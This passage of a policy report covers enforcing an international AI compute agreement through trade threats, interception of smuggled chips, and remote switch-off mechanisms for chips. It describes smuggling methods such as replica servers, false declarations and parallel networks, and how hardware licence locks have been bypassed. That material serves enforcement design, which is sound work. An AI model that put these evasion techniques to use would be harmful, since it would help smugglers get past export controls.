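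In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose using this kind of pressure before any violation, to obtain an agreement. They argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling, or holding back China's AI development, to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

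Whether China accepts depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. Let D be the value to China of the deal, R the value of racing with its present supplies, T the value of racing while throttled, and q the chance it gives to the United States carrying out the threat. China should accept if

D > qT + (1 − q)R

If, for example, R is 10, D is 7 and T is 4, China accepts only if it thinks the threat is more than 50% likely to be carried out. It must also believe that supplies will continue if it signs, because it gains nothing by agreeing if it expects to be cut off either way. The US has changed its policy on H20s, H200s and other chips often enough that China might doubt both the threat and the promise of continued supplies.

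The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it can't threaten to start doing so. But it can offer to lift the ban, or threaten measures it has not yet taken, such as ending cloud access or the servicing of older chipmaking machines. Lifting the ban would give China more chips and so shorten its breakout time. Offering access to rented chips, or to chips in jointly monitored data centres, would be safer.

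Threats also encourage the target to build its own industry. Tang and Tran warn that each additional condition on American chips can shorten how long China depends on them. Huang says restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), though Nvidia profits from selling to China. In the same report, Amodei opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

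The evidence from 2026 supports Amodei on this point, since Tang and Tran found that permission to buy H200s did not seem to change China's push for self-sufficiency. If China will build its own industry whatever Washington does, the US would lose little future influence by withholding chips. But the threat of a cutoff will weaken each year as Chinese factories improve, so it would be better to use it soon.

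### Retaliation

China can cut off supplies too. It refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and chipmaking machines. After it began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, a shortage of magnets closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week.

In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted Chinese firms, and ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. China's retaliation reversed the American extension in about a month. At the end of October, both governments agreed to suspend their new measures, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025).

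In October 2026, China also proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). For now, these restrictions would do much less damage than a rare-earth ban, because the draft exempts technology that is already public and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. But the draft would give Beijing a legal power it could use more harshly later.

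One reply is that vulnerability on both sides could help hold an agreement together, because each country would have something to lose by breaking it. The 2025 truce is some evidence for this, but it also suggests that Washington may give way when US factories start to close. Retaliation would be less of a problem if the United States and China acted together against a smaller state.

The coalition's members can also stockpile magnets and pay for refineries outside China before they threaten a cutoff. New refineries take years to build, so in the near term the stockpile would have to last as long as the cutoff. If the coalition planned to withhold chips for a year but had only three months of magnets, it would probably have to back down first.

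## Intercept and seize smuggled chips

A violator that can no longer buy chips openly can pay smugglers for them, so a supply cutoff also needs customs officers who can find smuggled chips. Interdiction means stopping and searching a shipment in transit, and seizing it if the law allows. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works for chips comes from US export controls on China, which Malaysia and other trading hubs help to enforce.

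### From tip to forfeiture

On 5 June 2026, customs officers searched cargo in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport and found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The paperwork listed the cargo as "computer components" and Malaysia as a transit stop on the way to another Asian country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). A complete interdiction has seven steps, and officials need legal authority for each.

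| Step | What officials do | Authority they need |
|---|---|---|
| Tip or data match | Compare export filings with shipping records and watch lists | Access to commercial data, and permission to share it with foreign customs |
| Hold | Keep the cargo at the port or airport | Customs powers that also cover transit cargo and free trade zones |
| Inspection | Open the crates and identify the chips | Power to search cargo without a court warrant |
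| Proof that a permit was required | Establish the chip model, the destination and the missing permit | A control list that includes the chip, and a law that covers transit |
| Seizure | Take custody of the servers | Power to seize goods that lack a permit or carry a false declaration |
| Forfeiture | Transfer ownership to the state | A court order or formal procedure, with notice to the owner |
| Tracing | Follow payments, messages and earlier shipments | Search warrants, orders for bank records, and legal assistance from other countries |

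Officials can get tips about smuggled chips from employees, rival sellers or intelligence agencies, but they can also find suspicious cargo by comparing records. American exporters have to file shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, can read them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes checking these filings against licences, air waybills, carriers' tracking data and warehouse logs. If a licence names a warehouse in Singapore that has no record of the servers arriving, customs officers in nearby hubs can start looking for them. But smugglers can forge documents, and Avellar and Grunewald expect paperwork checks alone to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

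Smugglers can fool inspectors as well. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, stood in for servers that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Customs officers therefore need someone who can switch a server on and read the chips' serial numbers electronically.

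They then have to show that the shipment needed a permit. Since 2025, Malaysia has required one for the export, transit or transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. (Transshipment means moving cargo between carriers on its way to a third country.) Without such a rule, officers could find smuggled servers but have no local law that stops them from leaving the country. A false declaration is a useful second ground for seizure, because customs laws nearly everywhere punish lying about cargo.

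Seizure gives the state custody of the chips, and forfeiture gives it ownership, usually after the owner has had a chance to object. A compute agreement should specify what happens to forfeited chips, since an ordinary customs auction could put them back on the market. A declared data centre could use them, or the authorities could destroy them.

Tracing often takes the longest. The Malaysian officers called in a local firm that had handled the shipment, but payment records and company files may be in several other countries, and formal requests for them can take months.

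### Why ports are easier than the high seas

Customs officers have their strongest powers in their own country's territory. They can usually search cargo there without a warrant, and the importer or carrier has to give them paperwork to check. Territorial waters extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, and foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through them. On the high seas, a ship is generally under the jurisdiction of only its flag state, the country that registered it. Other governments need that state's consent to board, except in a few cases, such as piracy or ships without a nationality.

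A country that lawfully boards a ship might still have no right to seize its cargo. In December 2002, at the request of the United States, a Spanish frigate stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea. The ship was sailing from North Korea without a flag, and its crew had painted over its name, which gave the Spanish grounds to board. They found 15 Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen then said it had bought the missiles. No international law prohibited the sale, and the United States let the ship deliver them.

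President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) five months later. More than 100 governments have endorsed its principles, which commit them to stopping shipments related to weapons of mass destruction and to seriously considering requests to board their ships. The initiative created no new legal powers, so its members rely on their own laws and existing international law. China has never joined. Members would also have to agree to extend the principles to AI chips.

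The United States has boarding agreements with 11 countries, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which have the world's largest ship registries. Under the agreement with Liberia, American officers may board a Liberian-registered ship if Liberia does not answer a request within two hours. An AI agreement could copy this rule for ships suspected of carrying undeclared chips. The rule would not help against a violator that uses ships under its own flag.

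A UN Security Council mandate can remove the need for consent, but the Council rarely goes that far, and any permanent member could veto a mandate aimed at itself or a friendly state. In 2016 the Council let states search ships off Libya for illegal arms if they had first tried in good faith to get the flag state's consent. Even so, a German team that boarded a Turkish freighter under this mandate in November 2020 abandoned the search when Turkey objected. The Council's 2009 resolution on North Korea asked states to inspect suspicious ships on the high seas only with the flag state's consent. A flag state that refused was supposed to direct the ship to a port for inspection.

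Smugglers may be able to move AI chips entirely by air. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so 10,000 chips would weigh roughly 160 tonnes before packaging. Two or three large cargo aircraft could carry them. A government can search an aircraft that lands on its territory, but it has no general right to force down a foreign one over the ocean. The most useful members of an interdiction network are therefore countries with busy cargo airports, although a direct flight from an uncooperative supplier to the violator would avoid them.

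### What governments have caught

Malaysian officials valued the 72 servers they seized in June at 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million. On 15 October they found 30 more in the same free trade zone, worth about $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The October servers were worth more than twice as much each, which suggests they held newer chips. If every server held eight chips, the two seizures captured 816 chips.

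Officials suspect that the same syndicate sent both shipments, so the June seizure apparently did not stop it. They have linked the syndicate to at least five cases, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The June and October shipments alone were worth 102 million ringgit.

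These seizures are small compared with the likely amount of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken about 466,000 chips to China by the end of 2025, including 280,000 that year. The 816 chips from Malaysia equal about 0.3% of the estimate for 2025. Counting seizures elsewhere would raise that share. In December 2025, for example, prosecutors in Texas said they had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash from one network.

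Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI combined two methods. One starts with alleged cases and assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists have found roughly a quarter of the total. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by what each might sell. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for that year. The agreement is weak confirmation, since Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the CNAS estimate.

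American prosecutors have pursued much larger smuggling operations than the Malaysian ones, but mostly after the servers were gone. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced the arrest on 1 October of a technology company owner accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026). NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026) describes a similar delay in a case involving Thailand.

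| Case | Alleged shipments or plot | Charges or arrest | Alleged size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese nationals in California | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Buyers for a firm in Thailand | 2023 | March 2026 | 750 servers, about $170 million |
| Owner of a California server company | 2023 to 2024 | October 2026 | More than $300 million |
| Three men linked to Super Micro | Includes April and May 2025 | 2026 | $2.5 billion |

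Most of these remain allegations. In the Super Micro case, a contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, but the company's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

*5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that need authorisation over a mobile network, notes that investigators in the Californian cases reconstructed the routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. Epoch AI says smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender once can reveal earlier deals. Evidence of those deals helps prosecutors, but the chips involved may already have finished a prohibited training run.

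This record may be a poor guide to enforcement under a treaty. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China today, so smugglers only need to avoid the authorities until the chips reach the border. If China joined a compute agreement and enforced it, smugglers would also have to hide from Chinese police, but conditions would be much as they are now if China were the violator.

### The agency behind the controls

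BIS is small for an agency that oversees American exports of everything from machine tools to chips. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted 585 funded positions there in fiscal year 2024 and found no long-term plan for how many people the agency needs. Its 2026 budget is $235 million (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*), less than a tenth of the alleged value of the Super Micro scheme.

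The administration has asked Congress for $450 million in 2027, which would pay for 1,077 positions, including 290 additional enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Fines seem more likely to cover the agents' cost in cases against American companies with assets that BIS can reach than in cases against shell companies abroad.

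Extra agents will not help if their superiors don't want the cases pursued. In December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) cited unnamed insiders who said that department leaders had obstructed investigations and that some investigators had turned to the FBI. The allegations are serious but unproven. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had told Congress in July that the agency was carrying out its mission "more strongly than ever" (written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). A treaty body could reduce its dependence on one department by sending each tip to customs officers in several countries at once.

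### A covert cluster of 10,000 chips

Suppose a state wants to smuggle in 10,000 chips. It needs 1,250 eight-chip servers, or 42 shipments of about 30 servers each, the size of the October seizure in Malaysia. If customs officers have an independent 10% chance of stopping each shipment, then

chance of stopping at least one = 1 − 0.9^42 ≈ 99%

Yet the state can expect 90% of the chips to arrive. With 9,000 H100s instead of 10,000, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 321 days rather than 289. The state could also order about 11% more chips to make up for the losses. At the October price, this would add about $56 million to the original servers' cost of about $508 million.

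A 10% interception rate may be optimistic. At 1%, the chance of catching even one of the 42 shipments falls to 34%. The smuggler can also send fewer, larger shipments. With five shipments of 250 servers and a 10% interception rate, the chance of at least one seizure is 41%, although each seizure would remove a fifth of the state's cluster.

How much a seizure achieves depends largely on how quickly it leads police to the rest of the network. The next table assumes that one network sends all 42 shipments, one a week, that officers have a 10% chance of stopping each one, and that deliveries end for good once police close the network.

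| Time from first seizure to closing the network | Expected share of the chips that arrive |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Four weeks | 30% |
| Six months | 73% |
| Police never close it | 90% |

If the Malaysian officials are right about the syndicate, it was still sending servers more than four months after the June seizure. A careful violator would also use several networks that know nothing about each other, or send everything within a few days. Either would leave police less time to use what they learned from the first seizure.

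A seizure may be more valuable for warning inspectors that someone is assembling an undeclared cluster than for the chips it captures. If shipments are weekly and each has a 10% chance of being intercepted, the first seizure comes around the tenth week on average. That is more than seven months before the last delivery, and perhaps before training starts.

The best-known interdiction associated with the PSI helped expose the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003, American and British intelligence learned that the German-owned ship *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts for Khan's network. The ship's owner agreed to send it to an Italian port, where officials removed the parts. Libya renounced its nuclear programme two months later, but how much the seizure contributed is disputed, because Libya had begun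 secret talks with Britain and the United States earlier that year.

Interdiction is therefore most useful for exposing networks and delaying a covert cluster. Governments should not rely on it to deny a determined state 10,000 chips, and it can do nothing about chips already installed. (Seizing those from an unwilling state would take military force.)

### What would improve the odds

More countries could require permits for transit. Malaysia's rule covers chips of US origin, but a compute agreement would have to cover Chinese chips too. In November 2026, the United States announced that sales to five more countries would need licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The five are Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries,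 but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). The licences should give officials a record of the buyer before the chips leave. Smugglers will presumably look for hubs outside the rule, so members need a quick way to add countries.

With a shared register of serial numbers, an officer who opens a crate could look up each chip's last lawful owner within minutes and send investigators there the same day. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS has records of how many chips companies have shipped, but not of what is at each site now. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although certain approved data centres must keep them and report twice a year. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes licences that identify the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers, as well as supervised disposal of broken chips so that owners cannot resell working ones as scrap.

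Officials could test the register by asking an owner to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice. An owner that had sold those chips could not return them. Avellar and Grunewald rate this test as highly effective but untried in export control. Locating chips remotely helps less with intercepting shipments, because chips are switched off while being shipped.

Smuggling 1,250 servers takes warehouse workers, accountants and freight agents, any of whom might report the scheme for enough money. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects because of their information. It would also guarantee confidentiality, protect employees from retaliation, and require a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026, and it was next due to go to the House for final passage, according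 to Senator Mike Rounds' office (*Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April.

Two features of the bill would work poorly in a compute agreement. It allows 60 days before an investigation has to start, and a smuggler who sends a shipment every week could send eight more in that time. It also ties the reward to the fine that BIS collects, so an informant whose boss keeps money beyond the reach of American courts may get nothing. A treaty fund could instead pay informants a fixed share of the value of the seized chips. At 10%, a tip leading to the October seizure would have earned about $1.2 million.

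Shared watch lists would help customs officers recognise a freight company that another country has already caught smuggling. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recommends joint investigations and data-sharing agreements with hubs such as the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong, and posting American attachés there. The lists should include directors, addresses and bank accounts as well as company names, because a smuggler can register a new company in days. Companies also need a way to get off the lists, or one mistaken entry could ruin an honest freight business.

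Even a good screening system will stop many lawful shipments. Suppose 1% of server shipments are illegal, and the system flags 90% of those and 5% of the lawful ones. About 85% of the flagged shipments will then be lawful. Officers need to release these quickly, and whoever ordered the hold should compensate the owner.

In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The United States refused to apologise or pay compensation, and Chinese officials still remember the case. China would have more reason to cooperate with searches under a compute agreement if compensation were automatic. Covering honest mistakes would be cheap. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, wrongly holding 30 eight-chip servers for two weeks would cost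 their owner about $160,000.

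## Build the means to switch chips off

Sanctions, supply cutoffs and customs seizures all leave a violator's installed chips running. To stop those chips, officials have to cut the power at the data centre or have some control over the chips themselves. Remote disablement means making a chip stop or slow down by sending it a command or letting its permission to run expire. Engineers have built parts of such systems, but a treaty body could remotely disable almost none of the AI chips in use today.

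### Cutting the power

Inspectors at a declared site can watch the operator shut down the servers, then lock the circuit breakers and seal the storage that holds the checkpoints. They need a plan of the electrical system beforehand, because a data centre disconnected from the grid can still run on batteries for minutes, and usually on diesel generators for a day or more. Checking that the chips stay off is easier. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, and a power meter would show at once if someone restarted it.

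The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a shutdown whenever the Coalition Technical Body cannot tell whether AI hardware is being used for something prohibited. Inspectors or approved equipment must then keep checking that the hardware stays off. Either member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decision. The nuclear industry already accepts constant supervision. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world.

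Seals and cameras can't stop a host government from restarting a facility. In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its Yongbyon reactor and expelled the inspectors. It restarted the reactor about two months later. A data centre could resume training from its last checkpoint within hours. Cutting the power therefore works against companies, and against governments that still admit inspectors. Once a government has expelled them, it can turn the power back on, so outsiders need a way to switch off the chips without anyone on site.

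| Method | What someone must build in | Who controls it | How fast it acts | Effect on lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Lockable breakers, meters, cameras | Operator, under inspectors' eyes | Seconds once inspectors are at the breakers | Everything at the site stops |
| Remote command | A receiver that checks signed commands | Whoever holds the signing key | Seconds, if the chip is online | None until someone sends the command |
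| Expiring licence | A clock and a lock that the owner cannot reset | Whoever signs renewals | Up to the full length of the licence | Chips stop if a renewal is late |
| Metered licence | A tamper-resistant counter of operations | Whoever signs new allowances | When the allowance runs out | Users must estimate their needs in advance |
| Limits on links | Slow connections between groups of chips | Inspectors, or the chip's firmware | Always active, but only slows the run | Some large jobs become impractical |
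| FlexHEG | A second processor in a tamper-resistant case | Whoever may change its rules | Depends on the rule | Extra cost, and all the risks of the chosen rule |

### Commands and licences that expire

A remote command is the easiest chip-level method to understand. An official signs a message with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip checks the signature and shuts down. Manufacturers of other machines already do something similar. In 2022, Russian troops took 27 tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and shipped some to Chechnya, where the people who received them found they had been locked remotely. But a violator who expects such a command can disconnect the data centre from the internet before training starts, so that the chips never receive it.

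A chip that needs an expiring licence will stop working when the licence runs out, even if its owner disconnects it. The owner can fetch renewals over the internet or carry them into an isolated data centre on a memory stick. James Petrie described a version for existing chips in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Minimal Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024). Firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip, would check for a licence before letting the chip do any work. Petrie thought this could be ready within a year on chips with certain common security features, which public documents suggest the H100 has. The chip must block unofficial firmware and any return to an older version without the licence check.

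The drawback is that refusing a renewal does nothing until the old licence expires:

unlicensed computation ≤ number of chips × FLOP per second × seconds left on the licence

The next table gives the worst case, in which the violator renews every licence just before officials start refusing renewals. It again uses 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each H100.

| Length of licence | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
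|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

A 30-day licence would therefore let 100,000 H100s finish a run of 10^26 FLOP after the first refusal. A seven-day licence would stop them a quarter of the way through. Licences would have to last less than seven hours to keep the chips below the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

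Short licences make lawful users more vulnerable to failures in the renewal system. If chips renew a seven-day licence every day, the system can fail for six days before a hospital's chips shut down. If the licence lasts seven hours, a cyberattack or a bad software update at the licensing office could stop lawful chips worldwide within hours. But each day added to the licence also lets a violator train for up to a day longer.

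Chips with expired licences could slow down instead of stopping, which would ease this trade-off. At a tenth of normal speed, 100,000 H100s would need 289 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, while a hospital could still run its most urgent work. Governments could also set licence lengths by cluster size, with a day for the largest and a month for small ones, provided inspectors make sure nobody pools small clusters.

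### Licences that count operations

A metered licence lets a chip perform a fixed number of operations. If inspectors approve a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 chips, they can give each chip an allowance of 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The run then cannot exceed its approved size, whatever the owner does and however long officials take to notice. Raising the chips' utilisation from 40% to 60% allows 50% more training before a time-based licence expires, but under a metered licence it only uses up the allowance sooner.

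Running a model also takes operations, and a simple meter counts them the same way as training operations. An allowance that lets 10,000 H100s run at the same rate for a month is about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the draft's ceiling for a training run. An owner could also save up unused allowances and use them all on one run. Metered licences therefore suit chips that inspectors have set aside for an approved run. Allowances for ordinary use would also need an expiry date and probably an independent check on what the chips are doing.

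The chip would also have to count lower-precision operations, or a violator could evade the limit by changing the number format. Because chips do 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones, the draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is larger.

### Limits on the links between chips

In a large training run, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a group of chips answering users' questions mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology and would not require inspectors to see anyone's code.

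A rough example shows how large the difference is. At two bytes per weight, each update to a model with 500 billion weights is one terabyte. Sending one update over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes 2.2 hours, so sending 10,000 would take about two and a half years. The same 128 chips might produce 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, which at four bytes per token is 3.2 megabits per second, or about 0.3% of the link's capacity.

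However, training methods that communicate less weaken the limit. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Google DeepMind researchers trained small language models on separate groups of chips that exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. If this worked equally well for the large model, the 10,000 updates would need 20 exchanges, and the transfers would take under two days in total. Cutting the link to 10 megabits per second would lengthen the transfers to about six months again. The link could still carry ordinary text answers, but might not be able to carry long prompts, images and video.

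Link limits work before anyone detects a violation, but they don't stop a run. A government that has expelled the inspectors can also install faster cables unless the chips themselves can't use them.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, could enforce any of these rules. Engineers would put a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip and enclose both in a case that disables the chip if someone tries to open it. The guarantee processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with, and check the AI chip's licence. Because the rules would be written in software, treaty members could change them without replacing the hardware.

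In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues were less optimistic, citing a 2024 estimate of two to five years for mechanisms that could resist a capable state cheating in secret. They said they knew of no significant progress since that estimate was published. Less secure versions might take only months.

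Rival governments would also have to trust the same device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* explains that an ordinary commercial security chip probably would not be good enough, because chipmakers hurry to release products and their customers cannot easily judge how secure those products are. States also worry about deliberate flaws, since many people suspect that the US National Security Agency weakened an encryption standard called Dual_EC_DRBG. Countries could instead design the device together and justify each choice to one another, perhaps building on open-source projects such as OpenTitan.

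If the blocs cannot cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this raises the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The arrangement stops either bloc from secretly letting its own chips break the rules. But it doesn't seem to stop one bloc's processor from locking the other bloc's chips, which would happen if a hidden flaw made that processor give wrong answers.

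Factories need watching too. Aarne and Petrie propose examining one finished device in 1,000, chosen at random. If someone has tampered with n devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

which is 63% for 1,000 devices and more than 99.99% for 10,000. If the examination recognises a tampered device, it will almost certainly expose an attempt to build a large cluster from them. It would probably miss someone who needs only a single compromised device to copy a model's weights.

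### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

None of these locks is as close to wide use as location verification, which shows officials roughly where a chip is but cannot stop it. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within t seconds means that the chip is at most

150,000 km × t

away, which is half the distance that light covers in that time. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is therefore no more than 750 km away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, could not reply in under 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The main weakness is the secret key with which the chip signs its replies, because someone who extracted it could answer from a different place.

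Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s. Alphabet uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that it had no kill switch. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory outside the United States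 for "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. BIS will be able to use the results in its audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A smuggler will not install the software, so it may mainly show which chips have stopped reporting. Nvidia will still send people to customers' sites to check that the chips are there.

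Congress may add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. As introduced in May 2025, the act gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips. According to CSIS, more invasive features, such as slowing chips down or collecting data on their use, would have to wait for a feasibility study. The text CSIS analysed also forbids any feature that could disable a chip without due process, so the act would not give officials a way to switch chips off.

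Even the first stage could be fairly weak. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply: inspecting the facility, accepting a company's word, or having the chip signal its location when it comes online. If a company's word is enough, a dishonest company can lie. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the act, presents this flexibility as an advantage because auditors could visit data centres that stay offline for security.

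Chipmakers and supporters of the act disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who once designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing. Trade groups also want proof that the technology works at global scale before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, presumably because the technology would have to be widely used before anyone could prove that.

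In 2025 Foster was planning a bill that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Newsroom America. This requirement would be a form of remote disablement, which the Chip Security Act does not include.

### Chips already in use

A law that covers only new chips would not affect existing ones. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. At the failure rate estimated earlier, about 15 million of today's frontier AI chips would still work after three years. Even if new chips with locks outnumbered them by then, the old ones would be just as useful to a violator.

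New firmware could add a licence check to existing chips, but owners can decline to install it. Inspectors would have to install it at declared sites, or treaty members could make it a condition of repairs, software support and permission to keep the chips. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit chips with better security in one to two years if governments already knew where they were, but chips that nobody has found would still run without a licence check.

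The retrofit should start with the largest clusters. A hundred sites with 100,000 chips each would hold 10 million chips, and inspectors there could cut the power while the retrofit was under way.

### Attempts to break the locks

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what customers do with its chips. In February 2021 it launched a graphics card that ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The next month, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its software that removed the limit. By May 2022, outside programmers had restored full mining speed on most of its restricted cards. These were consumer products with much less at stake, so a better-engineered limit might be harder to remove. But the case still shows that one software flaw can unlock every copy of a chip at once.

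Attacks on the hardware are harder to repeat thousands of times. If a technician needs four hours to disable one chip's lock without destroying the chip, a hundred technicians working 40-hour weeks would need ten weeks to unlock 10,000 chips. That delay is useful if inspectors notice the work, but a violator could also do it secretly before starting the training run.

*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by a team including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, describes an attack on the protected modes of recent Intel and AMD processors. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, the team obtained secret keys that these processors use to prove what they are running, and could then fake such proofs for systems with Nvidia AI chips. A state that owns the data centre has physical access and much more money. Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025),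 proposes spreading thousands of separate licence checks across each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. The design would need new chips, because nobody can add such circuits to old ones.

Scher and colleagues conclude that owners could probably bypass remote monitoring on current hardware. Until the technology matures, they want either inspectors on site or the chips switched off. Remote locks could still add a second barrier if a government expelled the inspectors.

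### Speed against a single point of failure

Supporters of remote disablement can reasonably argue that only force could stop an unwilling government's training run as quickly. Sanctions take months or years to work, whereas chips on one-day licences would stop within a day if the licences were not renewed. Unlike force, remote disablement would also spare people and buildings.

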